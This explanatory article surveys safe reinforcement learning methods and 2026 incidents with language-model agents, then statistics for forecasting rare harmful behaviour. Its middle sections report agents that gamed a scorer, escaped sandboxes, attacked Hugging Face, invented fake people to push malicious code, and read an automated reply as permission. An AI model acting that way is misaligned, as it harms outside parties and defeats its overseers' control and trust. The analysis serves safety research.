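C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β/σ

where C is at least the highest possible cost of a step, n is the number of measurements that describe a state, σ is the size of the random noise in the environment, and β sets the width of the ranges of uncertainty. With γ = 0.99, seven measurements and β = 1, this is about 361 × C/σ. If the model's uncertainty were only a hundredth of the noise, each step would add 3.6 times the highest possible cost to the estimate. The agent would then use the fallback policy all the time. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues treat λ as an adjustable setting. Lower values brought more reward, and higher values kept the cost more reliably within the budget.

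Discounting also weakens the guarantee. With γ = 0.99, a robot that has used 3 units of its budget of 10 could take an action at step 500 whose predicted cost is 1,000, although the same rule would reject that action at the start of the episode.

The proof rests on four assumptions. The first is that random disturbances follow a normal distribution. The second is that the dynamics, the reward and the cost change no faster than a known rate. The third is that the dynamics belong to a class of functions simple enough to learn from limited data. The fourth is that the fallback policy is safe in every version of the environment that the agent considers possible at the start. The formal statement also limits the fallback policy's cost in every state, because the agent might hand over control in any of them.

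### Tests on simulated robots and a real car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on several kinds of task:

| Task | Aim | What counts as cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | swing the pole upright | the cart leaves its permitted range |
| Two-legged walker | walk | a joint moves too fast |
| Humanoid | walk | a joint bends too far |
| Point robot | reach a marked place | touching vases, entering hazard zones |
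| Race car | reach a goal behind tyres | hitting a tyre (more at higher speed), leaving the arena |

Wendl and colleagues' main comparison covered five simulated tasks. They trained the fallback policies under slightly wrong physics, such as a pole of the wrong length, to imitate the gap between a simulator and reality. For each task, all the algorithms started from the same fallback policy. One of the three competing algorithms, SAILR, also hands control to a backup policy when an action looks too risky. The other two, CRPO and Primal-Dual, are standard methods for constrained problems but do not guarantee safety during training. Wendl and colleagues chose them because engineers would ordinarily use them.

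SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout training in all five tasks. Its reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the budget in the same task. It also kept within the budget in three further tests: when it controlled the cart from camera images, when its fallback policy came from two million recorded steps instead of a simulator, and when random noise of up to 0.25 disturbed controls that range from −1 to 1.

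The real-world test used a remote-controlled race car that chose an action 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER finished with about twice the reward of its fallback policy and kept the average safety cost within the budget during training. In a second version, the fallback policy was learned from 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER did similarly well.

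In another experiment, Wendl and colleagues examined what the fallback policy contributes by halving the radius of the point robot's target, which made it harder to find. SAILR with a fallback policy that only braked stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER, whose fallback policy could already reach the larger target. Agents that learned their main policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, whichever fallback policy they used. A good fallback policy therefore helps prevent accidents and also takes the agent to places worth exploring.

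These results concern average costs on tasks that reset after every episode. Wendl and colleagues list both the averaging and the resets as limitations of their work. They would like guarantees for particular dangerous states and a method for agents that have to learn without resets.

### Checking a policy against several possible worlds

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Vignola, Lee and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SOOPER, replace the amount added for uncertainty with a set of sampled models. Their agent draws M models of the environment that fit what it knows, and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is within a slightly reduced budget in every model. It rejects a policy that would make a car hit the tyres in one model, even if the policy does well in the others.

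They also turn exploration into a requirement. The agent maximises reward but must choose a policy expected to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the highest reward already meets that minimum, the requirement has no effect. When no safe policy can meet it any longer, the agent stops exploring. In SOOPER, by contrast, designers have to choose the size of a bonus for uncertainty, and a poor choice makes the agent explore too much or too little.

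The safety proof needs at least one sampled model to be close to the real environment. The number of samples that guarantees this with probability 1 − δ is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where n is again the number of measurements, B limits how far the real environment can differ from the initial model, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With n = 7, δ = 0.01 and favorable values of 1 for B and φ, the agent needs about 167,000 samples. With B = 2 and φ = 3, it needs about 7 × 10¹⁵. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their experiments with Gaussian processes and five in those with neural networks, and they say that the theorems do not cover the neural version.

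Small samples of models can miss rare dangers. If one plausible model in a hundred predicts a crash, there is a 74% chance that none of 30 independently sampled models predicts it, and a 95% chance that none of five does.

In simulated pendulum and cart tasks, two of the three ways of drawing samples still produced no violations. The third exceeded the budget slightly in the cart task, by an average of 0.025 over five repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.057. These figures would result if four repetitions had no violation and the fifth exceeded the budget of 1.5 by about 0.13, so the average obscures how uneven the repetitions were.

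On the same type of race car, over 75 episodes and three repetitions, the neural version improved on its starting policy and stayed within a budget of 15 units of collision energy. A version that checked only its models' average prediction had higher collision energy. The budget allows light contact with the tyres, but because it limits only the average across episodes, it would also allow a crash of 1,500 units in one episode out of a hundred. In simulation, Vignola and colleagues compared their algorithm with SOOPER on five tasks, with 25 runs each, and report that theirs was safe throughout and earned more reward.

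### Certifying the ground one cell at a time

Murali and colleagues return to small environments and try to reduce computation. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, is meant for machines with little computing power to spare, such as a Mars rover. The agent knows where each move will take it but not which places are safe. The algorithm replaces the Gaussian process with an average of nearby measurements, and each new measurement takes the same short time to process no matter how many came before.

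It certifies new ground with a single inequality. If g is the safety of a place, h the minimum acceptable value and L the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance, the agent considers a place safe if some place already certified has

lowest plausible g − L × distance ≥ h

In the Mars test, g is minus the tangent of the slope. Slopes above 29° are unsafe, so h, the lowest safe value of g, is about −0.55. The test sets L, the most that g can change from one grid cell to the next, to 0.08. If the agent is sure that a cell slopes by no more than 22°, that cell's lowest plausible g is about −0.40. The g of an adjacent cell can then be no lower than −0.48, which is above h, so that cell passes. The g of a cell two steps away could be as low as −0.56, so that cell does not pass until the agent has measured a cell closer to it. The agent also checks that it can get to each new cell and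 back.

They ran the algorithm on a 40-by-40 grid of real Martian terrain data and compared it with a version of SNO-MDP:

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Computing time, exploring | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, collecting reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Average reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Cells certified as safe, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |

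The 1,979 in the last row cannot be the number of different cells that the agent certified as safe, because a 40-by-40 grid has only 1,600 cells, and about a sixth of them were unsafe. Murali and colleagues do not explain the figure, so their claim of nearly three times as many safe cells is in doubt. The difference between no violations and one is also too small to rank the two methods. The saving in computing time is clearer, and it agrees with their tests on artificial grids. However, the agent needs more measurements, because it expands the safe area more cautiously.

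The guarantee depends on the value of L, which Murali and colleagues kept the same for the Martian terrain as for their artificial grids. If the ground somewhere steepens faster than L allows, as it would at a cliff edge, the agent can certify an unsafe cell as safe.

### Collecting data at the edge of what is known

Changing a policy during deployment is risky because each update can alter its behavior in untested ways. So *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy entirely in a simulator and keeps it fixed during deployment. While performing its task, the policy also gathers data along the edge of the region that the simulator describes well. Engineers can later use this data to improve the simulator and train the next policy.

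Roknilamouki and colleagues reward the agent for how it moves, because an agent rewarded simply for being at the edge goes to one point there and stays. They assume a map that gives the uncertainty U of each position, and designers choose a target level. Below that level, the agent earns reward for moving towards higher uncertainty, and above it, for moving back. Near the target, it earns reward mainly for moving sideways, along the line where uncertainty stays the same. If the target is 1, the weight on moving towards higher uncertainty is 0.46 at U = 0.5, 0 at U = 1 and −0.76 at U = 2, while the weight on moving sideways at those levels is 0.54, 1 and 0.24.

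In a simulated two-dimensional navigation task with five repetitions, the agent circled the uncertain area, rarely entered it, and then went to its goal. An agent rewarded for its position alone visited only a small part of the area's edge. The researchers supplied the uncertainty map themselves, so the test did not show whether a learned map would be accurate enough. In more than two dimensions, the agent could move sideways in many directions and might keep repeating one narrow loop.

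The method also has no safety budget. Entering the uncertain area reduces the agent's reward, but a large enough reward for the task could outweigh this. Roknilamouki and colleagues prove a limit on how much of its time the best policy spends away from the target level. Suppose that leaving brings no extra task reward and that the agent can move along the edge at 80% of the highest possible sideways speed. Ignoring small errors from step size, the limit still allows the agent to spend up to 43% of its time more than 0.5 units of uncertainty above or below the target. The uncertainty map doesn't show how bad the consequences of entering would be, so designers have to set the target level low enough that the agent can recover.

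### Blocking dangerous actions

SOOPER's cost check is a *filter*, a component that examines each proposed action and replaces it if its estimated danger is too high. The simplest filter is a person with a stop button, who, like a human mentor, is too slow for a car that acts 60 times a second.

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders and colleagues tried to automate human oversight of a learning agent. For about four hours, a person watched an agent learn to play Atari games and blocked every action that would have led to a "catastrophe", which the researchers defined separately for each game. They then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions and take over. In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, where catastrophes were simple to recognise, the classifier prevented all of them without slowing the agent's learning. In *Road Runner*, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the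 first level, the classifier made catastrophes rarer but did not eliminate them, because the agent found situations in which it failed to recognise the danger.

A filter's errors matter more when the agent is learning, because the agent can learn to exploit them. Suppose that 1,000 actions would be catastrophic and a filter recognises 990 of them. It is 99% accurate on a random sample of catastrophic actions. But if the agent earns reward from such actions, it will learn that those 990 never work and settle on some of the other ten, after which the filter stops none of its catastrophic actions.

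Training the filter also takes a lot of human attention if catastrophes are rare. If the filter needs 1,000 examples of catastrophic actions and the agent attempts one in every 10,000 actions, a person has to watch ten million actions. At one action per second, watching them takes 116 days without a break. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would need an infeasible amount of labor in more complex environments.

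More examples do not solve the harder problem of harms that none of the examples resemble. A filter trained only on collisions and falls may well rate it as safe for a robot to drive over a cable that powers a hospital ward, because the path is level and empty. A filter that blocked everything unfamiliar would have the same drawbacks as the agents that distrust new actions.

A filter based on predicted consequences, like SOOPER's, generalises better in one respect, because it can detect a collision that would happen in a new way, as long as its model predicts it. It still cannot account for a harm that the cost function leaves out.

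### Which assumptions hold outside the test track

The assumption that the cost function covers every harm is the first to fail in an open environment. The race car's cost function includes hitting the three tyres and leaving the arena. If a cat walked into the arena, running it over would add nothing to the cost. SOOPER's guarantee would still hold, because it covers only the specified costs.

A safe starting policy is easier to find, but it is safe only under the conditions its designers allowed for. If they left out ice, the agent would get no warning when ice appeared, because its safety check and its fallback policy both rely on the same incomplete set of possible worlds.

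Gradual change is a reasonable assumption for a car that is rolling freely, but less so when wheels start to slip or objects touch. The tests break this assumption, because the theorem requires costs to change gradually and the race car's cost jumps from 0 to the full energy of the collision as soon as it touches a tyre. SOOPER did well anyway, which suggests that the method can work despite some violations of its assumptions, though the theorem doesn't show how many.

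Vignola and colleagues have a good reply to the demand for fewer assumptions. They point out that without any prior knowledge, nobody can certify a policy as safe, since every action might be harmful in an unknown environment. An agent with a mentor needs assumptions too, including that the mentor is safe and that the agent's list of possible worlds contains the real one. The practical question is whether the assumptions are true of a particular machine in a particular place.

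These assumptions are close to true in many engineered settings. A factory robot arm, for example, works inside a cage, and engineers have already listed its hazards because safety rules require them to. The arm has a slow mode that has run for years, its manufacturer has measured how it moves, and a technician can reset it after a fault. Murali and colleagues add that engineers can estimate the maximum rate of change from data. The usual alternatives are to stop the arm from learning or to train it with a method that guarantees safety only after training has finished. A method like SOOPER performs better than the first and causes fewer accidents than the second.

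Designers can also limit a quantity that covers hazards they didn't foresee. If a sensor measures the force of every contact, a collision with a cat counts as much as one with a tyre of the same weight, even if no designer thought of cats. This extends the guarantee to many unforeseen accidents, provided the model can predict them. But the sensor would miss harm that involves no contact, such as the robot blocking a fire exit.

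## Language-model agents on real networks in 2026

A factory arm has a limited range of movements and a list of known hazards, but an agent built on a *language model*, a program that predicts text, can do anything a person can do by typing commands into a computer. The model writes a command, a surrounding program called a *harness* runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model uses the longer text to write the next command. In ordinary use, such an agent usually has no exploration bonus and keeps no count of what it has tried. Even so, in 2026 such agents broke into real computer systems that were not part of their tasks.

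### Where unfamiliar actions come from

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every *token*, a word or part of a word, that could come next, and the harness normally draws one at random. A *temperature* setting, T, controls how random the draw is by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose the model gives one token 99.9% and another 0.1%. The unlikely token comes up once in 1,000 draws at T = 1, once in a million at T = 0.5, and about once in 100 at T = 1.5. An unlikely token drawn early in a command can change the rest of the command.

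Random draws probably explain only a small part of what happened in 2026. The probability of each command depends on all the text so far, including every failed attempt, so a command that is almost impossible at the start of a task can become the most likely one after hours without progress. The agent may then do something nobody has seen it do before, with little randomness involved. Similarly, AlphaGo chose move 37 despite the move's low prior probability.

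Training also shapes these probabilities. Developers first train a model on a large body of text and then use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more probable. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning narrows or widens the range of things a model tries. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematical, coding and visual problems. The models that had undergone reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when allowed many attempts at each.

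For example, suppose that out of 100 problems, the trained model always solves the same 60, while the original model solves each of 80 problems on 10% of its attempts. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60 and the original solves about eight. With 100 attempts per problem, the trained model still solves 60, but the original solves practically all 80.

Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported a different result in the same year. They trained a small model for much longer, on more varied tasks and with measures to keep its answers from becoming too uniform. It then solved some problems the original model had failed on every attempt. The effect of reinforcement learning therefore seems to depend on how long and how varied the training is.

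Both studies used problems whose answers a program can check, and neither covered agents on a network. Even if training does narrow what an agent tries, it does not necessarily make the agent safer, because it may reinforce a habit of looking for ways around obstacles.

OpenAI found such habits when it investigated its models for a technical report in August 2026. During training, one agent had to set a particular time stamp on a test website's post, but the website had no way to do this. The agent searched its surroundings widely, gained full control of the computer and changed the time stamp. Another agent had to recreate a hidden program and found a way to copy it instead. Both received a reward. OpenAI also reviewed old training records and found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run.

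An agent that probes its surroundings for the first time is exploring, since it can't know what it will find. After training has rewarded many of these searches, the agent is exploiting a habit that has worked before when it probes, although each search may still lead it somewhere new.

OpenAI's finding does not prove that these rewards caused the later incidents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, wants independent investigators to determine whether particular training runs reinforce such misbehavior, according to the news site The Decoder.

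Long tasks and large numbers of agents give unlikely actions more chances to occur, as with the hundred robots that share a policy. If the agents can also communicate, they can all use what one of them discovers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 exercises. In each one, the agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it got in.

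The agents worked in separate *sandboxes*, computer environments that were supposed to have no internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal server. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers its products use to block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

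ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises were impossible because the specified flaw didn't give access to the flag. OpenAI reports that no model has produced a correct answer to 198 of the exercises, or 22%. OpenAI's figure may be lower because models passed some impossible exercises by routes the creators had not intended.

The 198 exercises that no model had solved made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without authorization. Each was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as an exercise that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

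Similar behavior had begun two months earlier. On May 8, an agent in training without internet access needed files from the internet. It tried and failed to get out through the shared server, but accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a file, and others soon did the same. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the server and it failed. OpenAI replaced it, blocked the known weaknesses and restarted its tests on July 7, but the agents had a new message board within about a day.

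OpenAI invited two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine the records. The results appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, these agents worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any exercise, and they could have passed by submitting those flags.

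The agents held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and their search for information about it led them to Hugging Face.

On July 10, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face exposed on the internet. Early the next day, it found a way to read data from the company's servers. At first, about 20% of the agents on the board took part in the attack, but the share rose above 90% after the method was confirmed. About 700 agents joined in all. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories.

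Much of the activity ended early on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network six days later.

The usual formula for repeated risks assumes that each agent acts independently, but these agents did not. An agent was unlikely to attack Hugging Face until another agent had found a way in, and then very likely to. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

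### What the agents wanted to know

METR used AI agents to sort through the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts in private datasets | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that might be useful later | 66 |
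| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60 of the 100 agents attacked mainly to understand the scorer, and roughly 30 did so mainly to find solutions or other agents' records. METR adds that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and were just looking for something interesting.

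These counts are uncertain. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and the AI agents that made them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that these agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose records they read. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what determined its choice.

The agents' behavior is further evidence that they were seeking information. Some set hidden alarms that would send a message to the board when the scorer examined their work. The agent that set the alarm would have finished by then, so only other agents could use the result. One message revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

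Some agents explicitly weighed the value of an experiment against what they could lose by running it. The agent that had proposed the alarms planned a more ambitious version, then estimated that it would help in less than 5% of cases, with perhaps a 20% risk that the agent would fail its own exercise. The agent removed the alarm minutes before submitting its work. Other agents had little to lose, because their exercises were impossible or because they thought the scorer would reject their work anyway. One of these decided to end its run early for an experiment and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

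The earlier example with two levers shows why an agent in that position takes large risks. Suppose the safe lever pays s per step instead of 0.5. Trying the other lever is then worthwhile when its chance of success q satisfies

q > s(1 − γ + γd) / (1 − γs)

where d is the risk of ruin. With γ = 0.99 and a 50% risk of ruin, the agent needs a 50% chance of success if the safe lever pays 0.5, but only about 0.5% if it pays 0.01. If the safe lever pays nothing, any chance of success is enough, however high the risk. An impossible exercise is a safe lever that pays nothing. The formula also counts only the agent's own ruin, so damage to a company outside the test does not affect the choice at all.

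In one case, a group of agents was trying to find out how to make their sandboxes restart. One volunteered to try a method that might permanently crash its own sandbox, and it never reported back. Within ten minutes, other agents were posting warnings against repeating the test. A single robot that falls into a canal may learn nothing from the fall, but a group of connected agents can lose a member and still learn from what happened. The group can therefore run experiments that would be too dangerous for an agent working alone.

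All these calculations depended on the agents' mistaken belief about how the test would score them. If they had known that a correct flag was enough, they would have had nothing to gain from studying the scorer.

### How often AISI saw such actions

The attack gives no useful rate for a single agent because the agents influenced one another so strongly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published rates from its own tests.

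In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The target was a simulated network, but the agents had access to the real internet so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over ten of the runs, that agents aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for its approval. The project's maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

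AISI then tested in a simulation whether models would do something similar, and published the results on September 28. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates. AISI counted completed *supply-chain attacks*, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use.

| Test | Model | Runs with the event | Event |
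|---|---|---|---|
| July, real internet | All seven models | 10 of 122 (8%) | Unsanctioned action on the internet |
| July, real internet | Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 9 of 43 (21%) | Same |
| July, real internet | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) | Same |
| July, real internet | The other five models | 0 of 44 | Same |
| September, simulated | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | Completed supply-chain attack |
| September, simulated | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | Same |
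| September, simulated | GPT-5.5 | 0% | Same |

The overall figure of 8% depends heavily on which models AISI ran. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, and it had taken unsanctioned actions in the same share of runs as it did in its 43, about 26 runs would have included such actions instead of ten. The runs were also not fully independent. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort.

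None of these percentages is an estimate for ordinary use. In both tests, AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. In July it also had no monitoring to stop an agent during a run. The agents' task was to break into something, which few ordinary users ask for. AISI also thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more creative and more transgressive solutions. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond its task. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

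After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. There is no evidence that the same reduction would apply to AISI's 29.2%, which came from a different task and a different kind of attack. If it did, that rate would fall to less than 0.3%. OpenAI also ran its automatic review system on records of the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

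If a model detected that the September test was a simulation, it may have behaved more freely, because nobody could be hurt, or more carefully, because somebody was probably watching. The real rate could therefore be higher or lower. AISI considers this the main weakness of its results.

In contrast to AISI's findings, OpenAI reports in a safety overview that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. Both findings can be correct, because GPT-6 Astra may be more careful in office work but more persistent, or simply more capable, when it has to break into a network. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have started attacks that it failed to complete, which a count of completed attacks would leave out. OpenAI acknowledged in a September 9 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence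 of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### Whether these actions are exploration

In a bandit problem, an agent can learn only how much reward each action gives, but on a computer network it can also look for facts that will help it choose other actions, such as how a scorer works. The agents can still count as exploring even though they were trying to pass their exercises, because a Bayes-optimal agent also explores only for the sake of later reward.

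The clearest recent example of such exploration was an authorized test that AISI published in December 2026. It used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

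AISI reported that the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined what they learned from different systems. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours. A configuration error in the simulated network gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards, as TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

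The test shows that these models can plan experiments over many hours. It doesn't measure how often they take unauthorized actions, because breaking into the network was the assignment.

In the Hugging Face attack, the search for information about the scorer was exploration in this sense. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping what it could do, and behaved somewhat cautiously. His description fits METR's findings about the agents' motives but covers only part of the incident. Once one agent had found a way in, hundreds of others repeated and extended a method they knew to work, which is closer to exploitation.

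The invented identities in AISI's July test are harder to describe as exploration, because the agent was deliberately pursuing a goal by means that the testers had not foreseen. An agent that creates a false person to recommend its own code may learn how the maintainer responds, but its main aim is to get the code approved. When people challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. AISI concluded that the agent acted this way to complete its task and that nobody had instructed it to deceive.

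Confusion among the agents about what they were allowed to do is a weak explanation for the Hugging Face attack. ExploitGym instructed agents to use only the specified flaw, and METR found that many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope. One noted that the user had authorized only the target server. Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did, although one agent refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious.

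Misunderstanding may have played a larger part in AISI's July test. OpenAI points out that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI is unsure when the agents realized they were dealing with real people. The agent's attempts to disguise its posts suggest it expected somebody to object, but a model that believed it was in a realistic game might have done the same.

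In September, AISI changed the instructions, which helped separate the two explanations. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets when AISI stated that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, so unclear instructions cannot account for every attack. Misunderstanding would still be a large part of the cause if clearer wording made the attacks much rarer, but "occasionally" is too vague to show how large.

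GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The theoretical agents that ask a mentor depend on an answer from someone who knows what is safe, so asking does not protect an agent that accepts an empty answer.

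In the Hugging Face attack, some agents asked one another for consent before acting. One wanted to email a researcher for access to a dataset and asked on the message board whether others consented or objected. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. So a clear refusal could stop an action, but the agents that gave or refused consent were also attacking Hugging Face or working alongside agents that were. In about 1,300 records, METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

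Further experiments could measure how much each explanation contributes. If researchers told agents exactly how the scorer worked, an agent that was only looking for that information would have no reason to search for it elsewhere. If they replaced the impossible exercises with solvable ones, they could see how much of the behavior came from having no legitimate way to succeed. Rewording the limits, as AISI did, tests whether agents misunderstood them. METR could not run such experiments on the main model in the July attack because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it.

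## Estimating the chance of behaviour too rare to appear in tests

AISI could estimate rates because the agents in its tests took unsanctioned actions fairly often. If a harmful action never occurs during testing, the tests give only an upper limit on its probability. Suppose an agent completes n independent tests without taking the action, and its true chance of taking it in each test is p. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when

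p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent never takes a particular action in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its chance of taking that action in a single use is about 3/n. If the chance were any higher, a clean record would be less than 5% likely. An agent with 1,000 clean tests could therefore still take the action about 3,000 times in a million uses. Five of the seven models AISI tested took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. If the runs were independent and the models shared one rate, the upper bound on that rate is 6.6%. Testers would need about three million clean tests to lower the bound to one in a million.

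### How close each test came to failing

A clean test gives little information about how close the model came to failing. Because a language model's outputs are partly random, a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a given query produces a given behavior its *elicitation probability*. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

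Many queries that look safe have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

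### Extrapolating the highest probability

As a model receives more queries, the highest elicitation probability among them can only rise, because each new query may be more dangerous than all the earlier ones. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Developers can estimate Q(1,000) from about 1,000 test queries, but they must extrapolate to estimate Q(1,000,000).

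Jones and colleagues do this with *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types of distribution. They assume the type called Gumbel. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the Gumbel assumption implies that for high scores

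ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting S to 1/n and converting back to a probability gives

Q(n) = exp(−C × n^(1/a)), with C = e^(b/a)

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies the logarithm of Q by the same fraction. Suppose that Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast is that it will keep shrinking by a third:

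| Number of queries n | Exponent | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The chance that at least one of n queries produces the behavior, if the model answers each query once, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities. For 100,000 queries in this example, it is about 12%, even though the most dangerous query typically has a chance of only about 2%. Many moderately dangerous queries contribute to the total.

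### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behavior. The first was giving dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. For each topic, a model wrote 100,000 queries designed to elicit the information. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. The second kind was choosing a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as resisting a shutdown. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying important data to an outside location. It answered them under about 100,000 different standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant.

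Test sets usually contained 100 to 1,000 queries, and the simulated deployments 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, Jones and colleagues also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, an approach they call the log-normal method. They measured average errors in powers of ten, which the table converts into factors.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific dangerous answer | 50 | 240 |
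| Share of queries likely to elicit a dangerous keyword | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one specific dangerous answer | 20 | 330 |
| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 12,500 |

A 50-fold error is large, but these probabilities are often tiny and span many powers of ten. The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate can make a dangerous model look safe. The extreme-value method underestimated the highest probability of a dangerous answer 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

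Most of the tests on dangerous information measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted those containing the keyword. Their estimates of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 when they assumed it would not rise above the highest in the test set.

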